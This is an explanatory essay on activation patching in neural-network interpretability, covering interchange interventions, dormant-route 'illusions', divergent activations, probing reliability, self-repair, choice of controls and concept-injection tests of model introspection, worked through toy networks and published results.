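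The algorithm predicts "Paris" after a patch from the Eiffel Tower or the Louvre and "Rome" after one from the Trevi Fountain, so the control patch also tests the description. In the invented example, all three predictions match the city with the higher logit, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. But the Trevi Fountain patch changed D by 1.5, whereas a patch that changed only the city would have left D unchanged. Accuracy doesn't measure side effects that are too weak to change the answer, so it is useful to report the size of the change as well.

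An interchange intervention can also test cases where the recovery score is useless. Geiger and colleagues describe a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one does. A simple algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the results. For example, the base input could be two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, and the source input a square and a pentagon followed by two triangles. Each has one matching pair, so the correct answer to both is "false".

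When the source's result for the second pair replaces the base's, the algorithm answers "true", because the first pair still matches and the second result is now "match" as well. If patching the network also makes it answer "true", that answer can't be a copy from either run, since both runs answer "false". A recovery score based on the answers would be undefined, because it would divide by the difference between the two runs' answers, which is zero. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm, and it agreed with the algorithm under every such intervention, including all 531,441 combinations of one base and two source inputs.

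In a trained network, one concept may be spread over several neurons that also carry other concepts. Suppose that two neurons have the values

n₁ = c + s and n₂ = c − s,

where c stands for the city and s for something else. In the base run c = 0 and s = 1, so the neurons have the values 1 and −1. In the source run c = 1 and s = 0, so both have the value 1. To change only the city, the researcher needs c = 1 and s = 1, which means setting the neurons to 2 and 0. She cannot do this by copying whole neurons. Copying n₁ changes nothing, and copying n₂ changes c and s together.

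Geiger and colleagues solve this by translating the activations into new coordinates, swapping one coordinate, and translating back. Here she would calculate c and s for both runs, replace the base's c with the source's, and calculate the neurons' new values. This makes the intervention on the concept more surgical if she has found the right coordinates. The swap also gives the neurons a pair of values that occurred in neither run, and the later layers may respond to them unusually.

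### Which causal claims a patch supports

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that activation patching allows researchers to make "definitive causal claims". That is fair for claims about what an activation does on a particular prompt. Replacing the activation raised D from −2 to 2.5, and neither chance nor a confounder could explain the change, because the researcher ran the same network with and without the replacement. Claims about what the activation means, or about how the network works without intervention, need further support.

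Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation makes the model refuse more often, the experiment shows that this intervention affects refusal on the prompts tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the same change would work against new ways of tricking the model.

They also doubt counterfactual claims, which concern what the model would have done with a particular prompt under an intervention nobody has tried. This seems less of a problem for an exact change to an activation than it is in medicine, because the researcher can make the change and run the same prompt again. The doubt is stronger when the researcher describes the intervention in terms of a concept, because many different activations could count as the model "treating the request as harmful", and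 they might lead to different answers.

Lin and Liu (2026) list three assumptions behind causal claims based on patching. The components the researcher studies must account for every causal route, the patch must not activate a normally dormant route, and the measure must reflect the property of interest. Not every claim needs all three. A researcher who hasn't found every contribution to the answer "Rome" can still say that one activation contributes to it, but she cannot say that she has found the whole mechanism.

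Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. In a second audit, of 30 papers, coders also found no such sections, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so the result is weak evidence about the main text.

A control patch only partly addresses these assumptions. The Trevi Fountain patch lets the researcher subtract the effect of a dormant route if any foreign landmark would activate it. But if only the combination of the Colosseum and Paris activates the route, its effect remains in the contrast, and she would wrongly count it as part of how the network normally uses the city.

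A patch that has no effect also needs careful interpretation, because the method may be unable to detect the information in that setting. Quirke tested this with a vector already known to carry a task. Adding it to prompts that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent, so the method could detect such a vector there. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, adding the same vector left the success rate at zero, even though the information was present.

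## When patches have side effects

A patch can produce exactly the output a researcher predicted and still mislead her about how the network works. In the landmark example, this happened because the activation carried several pieces of information and the patch replaced them all. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by replacing only the part of an activation that carries the concept, but these narrower patches can also have side effects.

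### Waking a dormant route

Consider a tiny network with one input, x, three hidden units and one output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
y = −2h₂ + h₃

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) use an example network to show how a patch can go wrong. The network copies its input to its output, and only the third unit passes the input on. They call the first unit, h₁, causally disconnected because the output does not depend on it. They call the second unit, h₂, dormant because it could affect the output but never varies.

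Suppose a researcher patches the combination h₁ − h₂ instead of a whole unit. The base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

1. In the base run the units are (1, 0, 1), so the combination is 1 and the output is 1.
2. In the source run the units are (5, 0, 5), so the combination is 5.
3. The patch raises the combination from 1 to 5 by the smallest possible change, which adds 2 to h₁ and subtracts 2 from h₂.
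4. The units are now (3, −2, 1), so the output is −2 × (−2) + 1 = 5.

The patched output equals the source output, so the recovery is 1. The researcher might conclude that h₁ − h₂ carries the input to the output, but h₃ actually carries it, and the patch did not change h₃. The patch converted part of the difference in the disconnected unit into a change in the dormant unit.

A control patch from another run with the same input would not reveal this, because it would leave the combination at 1 and change nothing. Copying both units in full would reveal it, because h₂ would keep its ordinary value, giving (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1. If these two units carried the signal, copying both in full should normally work at least as well as copying one combination of them.

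Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. In one test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name the person who receives it. It answers "Mary", using information about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, trying to make the model answer "John".

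They chose what to patch with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction (a weighted combination of an activation's numbers) until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They applied DAS to the full vector after layer 8 and to that layer's MLP, the component that processes each token's vector separately. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along the rest.

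| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference between the names | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole vector after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in that vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

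A reduction of 100 per cent makes the two names equally likely, and a larger one makes the wrong name more likely. The MLP direction fails both checks. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, and removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the full vector passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching there because everything that earlier layers have computed at that token passes through this vector, so none of it can bypass the patch.

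They found a stronger version of the problem in GPT-2 XL, using facts like the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction in an MLP to change one answer into the other. Patching along this direction often worked, but patching the whole MLP, or patching along the direction with its disconnected part removed, had almost no effect.

This may explain why researchers can change a fact in a network by slightly adjusting the weights of one layer, even when that layer does not seem to store the fact, as Peter Hase and colleagues had found. Makelov and colleagues proved that each of their patches has an equivalent edit to the weights. Such an edit can therefore succeed by creating a new pathway to the answer, so its success is poor evidence about where the network stored the original fact.

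### Were these really illusions?

Makelov and colleagues called their result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue, among other things, that the test for an illusion can wrongly classify a good explanation as one. (Atticus Geiger also co-authored the 2024 version of the original paper.)

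They return to the three-unit network and patch only h₃, plainly the right unit. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that cannot affect the output, (0, 0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, −0.4, 0.2). With inputs of 1 and 5, patching h₃ gives an output of 5, but patching along the remainder gives only 1.8, so h₃ looks like an illusion by this test.

The same calculation for the misleading combination gives 2.6, so the wrong direction looks better than the right one on this test. If we first rescale each remainder to length one, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, both patches give 5 and neither looks faulty. Removing the disconnected part is therefore not a reliable control by itself. Copying the units whole works better here, giving 5 for h₃ and 1 for the other two units.

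Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 Small is weak. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their earlier study of another language model, they had reached about 85 per cent. A change in the logit difference can look impressive without affecting an answer. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the logit difference halves but the model still gives the right name.

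Makelov and colleagues answer that a component can matter without reversing an answer by itself. Four attention heads write the information about name order and three others do most of the reading, so patching any one of them might change the logits without changing the predicted name. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it doesn't show that the MLP is normally one of those components. The two groups agree on that point. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached about 70 per cent accuracy in the full vector after layer 8 and about 4 per cent in the MLP.

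Their criticism of the experiment on facts is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. A direction that turns "Rome" into "Paris" for one pair of prompts might represent the city, or it might just make the model give the source prompt's answer. To distinguish these, the researcher has to test the direction on landmarks not used to find it.

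The word "illusion" matters less than the claim a researcher wants to make. Wu and colleagues are right that the patch shows what the network's later layers do with an unusual activation. But it would be wrong to count the dormant route as part of how the network normally finds the name.

### Activations the network never produces

After patching, the toy network's activations were (3, −2, 1), which no input could produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such activations divergent and show that they are common.

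In almost any network, copying individual units from one activation into another will eventually produce an activation that the network can't produce on its own. Suppose an activation has two numbers and its possible values fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. The only shapes that avoid this are boxes whose sides line up with the axes.

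Grant and colleagues also tested three popular methods on real language models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a simplified reconstruction of it, and a version of DAS. All three moved activations away from their ordinary distribution.

Divergence is sometimes harmless. The patch in the toy network changed h₁ from 1 to 3, which made no difference because the output does not depend on h₁. Divergence is also harmless if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, and the patch replaces one positive number with another that would not normally occur in that context. But a patch that doesn't affect the final output may still alter a layer in between, which would mislead a researcher studying that layer.

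Grant and colleagues give a small example of harmful divergence. An activation has four numbers, and three units in the next layer compute

r₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
r₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
r₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers "A" if the three results add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two possible activations. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

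| Activation | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds both times, but in the first case it works entirely through r₃, which is zero for every ordinary activation of either class. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think she had reproduced the way the network recognises A. She could have caught the mistake by comparing the units active in the patched run with those active in ordinary A runs.

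A patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that it can answer "C" when a signal from the context is strong enough. The signal normally has to be greater than 1, but after the first patch in the table it only has to be greater than 0.75. A researcher who tested only weak signals would see a clean change from B to A and miss that the patch had also made C easier to trigger. No experiment can cover every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing patches in several and reporting how far the patched activations diverge.

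Their remedy is to discourage divergence while DAS searches for a direction. They average ordinary activations in which the relevant variables have the values the patch should produce, then penalize patched activations that lie far from this average. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy.

In tests on artificial data, a modified penalty cut one measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Directions found with this penalty also worked better on classes that the search had not used. Across these experiments, differences in divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

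Grant and colleagues acknowledge most of the remedy's limits. It penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike, and it can reduce the use of hidden routes without eliminating it. An average can also be a poor target. In the example above, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which sets all three units to zero, so the network would classify the average A as a B. Pulling patches towards that point would stop r₃ from firing, but the patch would no longer work.

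### Changing one property and sparing the rest

Divergence measures how unusual an activation has become, not whether the patch changed the right information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) uses two scores to measure whether it did. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the property it targets, so an intervention with low completeness may barely change the supposed cause. Selectivity is how little the intervention changes other properties, so low selectivity means it has side effects.

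Their test used BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys ... the door", BERT should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock" because "boy" is singular. The researchers tried to change the activation so that it represented a plural subject, without changing how it represented the number of "keys". To check whether this worked, they trained classifiers to predict each property from the activation, using separate data in which the two properties were unrelated.

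Suppose that after an intervention the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that the subject is plural. The goal was 1, so completeness is 0.9. Suppose also that the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The largest possible change was 0.8, and half of it occurred, so selectivity is 0.5. Canby and colleagues combine the scores in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64.

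The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. Otherwise, an intervention that did nothing could do well by being perfectly selective.

These were the best results for each method in BERT's final layer:

| Method | Kind of intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
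| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Each method has an adjustable strength, and increasing it beyond some point reduced selectivity. The methods designed to remove the property did worst overall. One possible reason is that English has no sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural, so there is no ordinary activation for these methods to reproduce.

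In this version, nonlinear methods were more reliable in the first nine layers and AlterRep in the last three. The published version (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nonlinear methods are almost always more reliable, but still finds a trade-off in every method. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reported perfect completeness for a new method, HDMI, on tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. HDMI was also more reliable than three older methods on nearly all of these tests.

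Perfect completeness means only that a classifier predicts the new value with full confidence. The network may use the information differently from the classifier, and the classifiers were not trained on altered activations, so their predictions may be less accurate there. Selectivity also covers only the properties that somebody thought to measure, and there was just one in the BERT experiment.

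A control intervention could help with both problems. The researcher could use the same method at the same strength to change the number of "keys" while leaving "boy" singular. If this also made BERT choose "lock", she would know that the error can occur without changing the subject's number. A control that matched the test's side effects exactly would let her isolate the effect of the subject's number, even with an unselective method. Such a control is hard to find because the intervention on "boy" may disturb "keys" only slightly or in an unusual way.

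### When a real cause shows little effect

Side effects can also hide a cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) warns that patching tends to miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same output, which philosophers call overdetermination. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce the output, a researcher who disables them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

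In self-repair, a backup component does little until another component stops working. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who worked out how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about Mary and John, disabled the attention heads that normally copy the name and found that other heads took over. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues called a similar response the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

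For example, suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference and a later head adds 0.5. When the researcher disables the first head, the later head adds 2.5 instead.

| | First head | Later head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| First head disabled | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| First head disabled, later head held at its ordinary value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Disabling the first head reduces the logit difference by only 1, although that head supplied 3 of the original 3.5. The researcher can recover the 3 by also copying in the later head's output from the ordinary run, so that the later head cannot respond to the change. This effect of 3 is a controlled direct effect, like the effect of the injury-prevention programme with water heaters held at a safe temperature. Both figures are correct, but 1 is the effect of removing the head, while 3 is how much the head contributes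 when nothing is disabled.

When the network repairs itself, its equations stay the same, unlike those of mice that grow extra calcium channels. The later head applies its usual function to the vector it receives, so self-repair does not violate modularity. Self-repair is also easier to study than compensation in an animal, because the researcher can hold any later component at its ordinary value.

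A signal that many components share can be just as hard to find. Wu and colleagues looked for the name-order information in the individual attention heads of layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Patching a learned direction in any single head reversed none of the answers. Even patching the two most important heads together gave less than 20 per cent accuracy, while patching the combined output of the layer's heads gave about 48 per cent. Testing the heads one at a time would have suggested that the information was somewhere else.

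Mueller describes a related problem with chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component may affect a later component that affects the output, yet have no overall effect on the output.

Mueller's example is a feature in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists. An earlier study that looked for components affecting the model's answer found this feature but nothing that led to it. Mueller used the same method to look for components that affected the feature instead. He found some that detect individual numbers, which lead to others that detect sequences of numbers, and then to others that detect increasing sequences. The earlier study missed these steps because it measured only effects on the final answer.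 Including every such step would make the description of the network unmanageably long, so researchers have to decide how much of the chain they need.

### What common controls rule out

A common control replaces the vector that a researcher added to an activation with a random vector of the same length. This tests whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect, but it is a weaker control than it seems. The vectors in GPT-2 Small have 768 numbers, so a random vector typically moves the activation along any particular direction by only about 1/28 of its own length (one divided by the square root of 768). If the test vector activates a dormant route that depends on one direction, the random vector probably won't. A vector for a different concept, found in the same way, is usually a better control because it also comes from real activations.

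Patching a different location is a control for claims about where a model produces a behaviour. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch reported in 2025 that well-chosen edits at random locations could change a model's behaviour as effectively as edits at the locations earlier methods had identified. An effective edit at the expected location is therefore weak evidence that the model normally produces the behaviour there.

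Repeating a patch with an untrained component tests whether the result depends on anything the network learned. Makelov and colleagues sampled random weights for an MLP, matched the size of its output to the real MLP's, and used DAS to find a direction in it. They then added the change this patch produced to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the direction from the trained MLP had. The random MLP could not have learned anything about names, so the patch must have worked because of where the MLP sits in the network. As Makelov and colleagues note, Julius Adebayo and colleagues had already used a similar check in image recognition in 2018, showing that some popular methods for highlighting important pixels gave much the same results for trained and untrained networks.

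### Asking a model about an injected concept

Unrelated questions are useful when the outcome is the model's own report. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used a technique called concept injection to test whether the company's Claude models could detect changes to their own activations. He took the activation associated with a word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it processed a conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. The most capable models sometimes reported an injection and named the right concept, but they usually failed to do so.

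The hypothesis is that the presence of an injected concept causes the model to report it correctly. As a side effect, a large disturbance might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Runs without an injection cannot rule this out, because they measure only how often the model gives false reports when undisturbed. Lindsey therefore also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

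This is a well-designed control, since the injection is identical and only the question changes. But its strength depends on how firmly the model would have answered "no" anyway. Suppose that an injection adds 3 to the logit of "yes" relative to "no", whatever the question, and that the model detects nothing. In these invented figures, a negative number means that it answers "no":

| Question | Without injection | With injection | Answer with injection |
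|---|---|---|---|
| Do you notice an injected thought? | −2 | 1 | Yes |
| Can people breathe underwater? | −8 | −5 | No |
| An unrelated question about which the model is less sure | −2 | 1 | Yes |

If the researcher asked only about breathing underwater, she would see no false "yes" and might conclude that the model had noticed the injection. A stricter control would use questions on which the model favors "no" no more strongly than it does on the question about injected thoughts. She could also compare the logits, which shift by 3 in every row.

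A general tendency to say "yes" would not explain how the model named the right concept. But adding the vector for "ocean" can make a model more likely to write about oceans whatever the question is. As a control, the researcher could inject the vector and ask the model to name any word, or tell it that a thought has been injected and ask it to guess which. If the model said "ocean" just as often in these controls, naming the concept would add little evidence of detection. A report of the injection would be more convincing if it came before the model had written anything about oceans, because the model could not then be inferring the injection from its own text.

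These controls would not show how detection works. The model might have a general ability to monitor its own activations, or it might only detect that something is abnormal. Vectors for other concepts would help to distinguish these explanations, because they would also make the activations abnormal but would not carry the concept that the model is supposed to name.

### Who chooses the variables?

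Every control in these experiments depends on a decision about what the cause is, and a sceptic can object that the mathematics of causation doesn't determine that decision. Before testing whether an activation represents "the city", or whether a head makes a model "truthful", a researcher has to say what counts as the city or as truthfulness, and different definitions call for different controls. In practice, people decide by looking at examples and judging whether the results match what they meant, so when a patch is precise, it can be hard to notice that the concept is vague.

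The history of DAS partly supports this objection. The same patch from the Colosseum to the Eiffel Tower fits both an algorithm that looks up a landmark's city and one that returns the source prompt's answer. Grant and colleagues cite Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025), who argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can match any algorithm to a network. If so, researchers learn little from finding a match unless they restrict the method, and the restriction is another human choice.

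The best reply is that the network can still fail the test after a researcher has fixed her definition, method and controls. Nobody's judgement determined that the MLP direction would reverse only 4.2 per cent of the answers, while the direction in the full vector would reverse 74.8 per cent. Testing on new prompts is especially useful because an algorithm that returns the source's answer and one that looks up the city would give different answers when the next question is about the landmark's country.

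Others can also check the choice of variables. If a researcher publishes her rule for deciding whether an answer is truthful, along with the examples she labelled, others can apply the rule and see whether they agree. Someone who objects to her definition can propose another, choose a control to suit it, and run the patch again. Even if everyone accepts her variables, others may also be good. In the three-unit network, the output is equally x and x − x + x, and Wu and colleagues point out that both can accurately describe the same computation.
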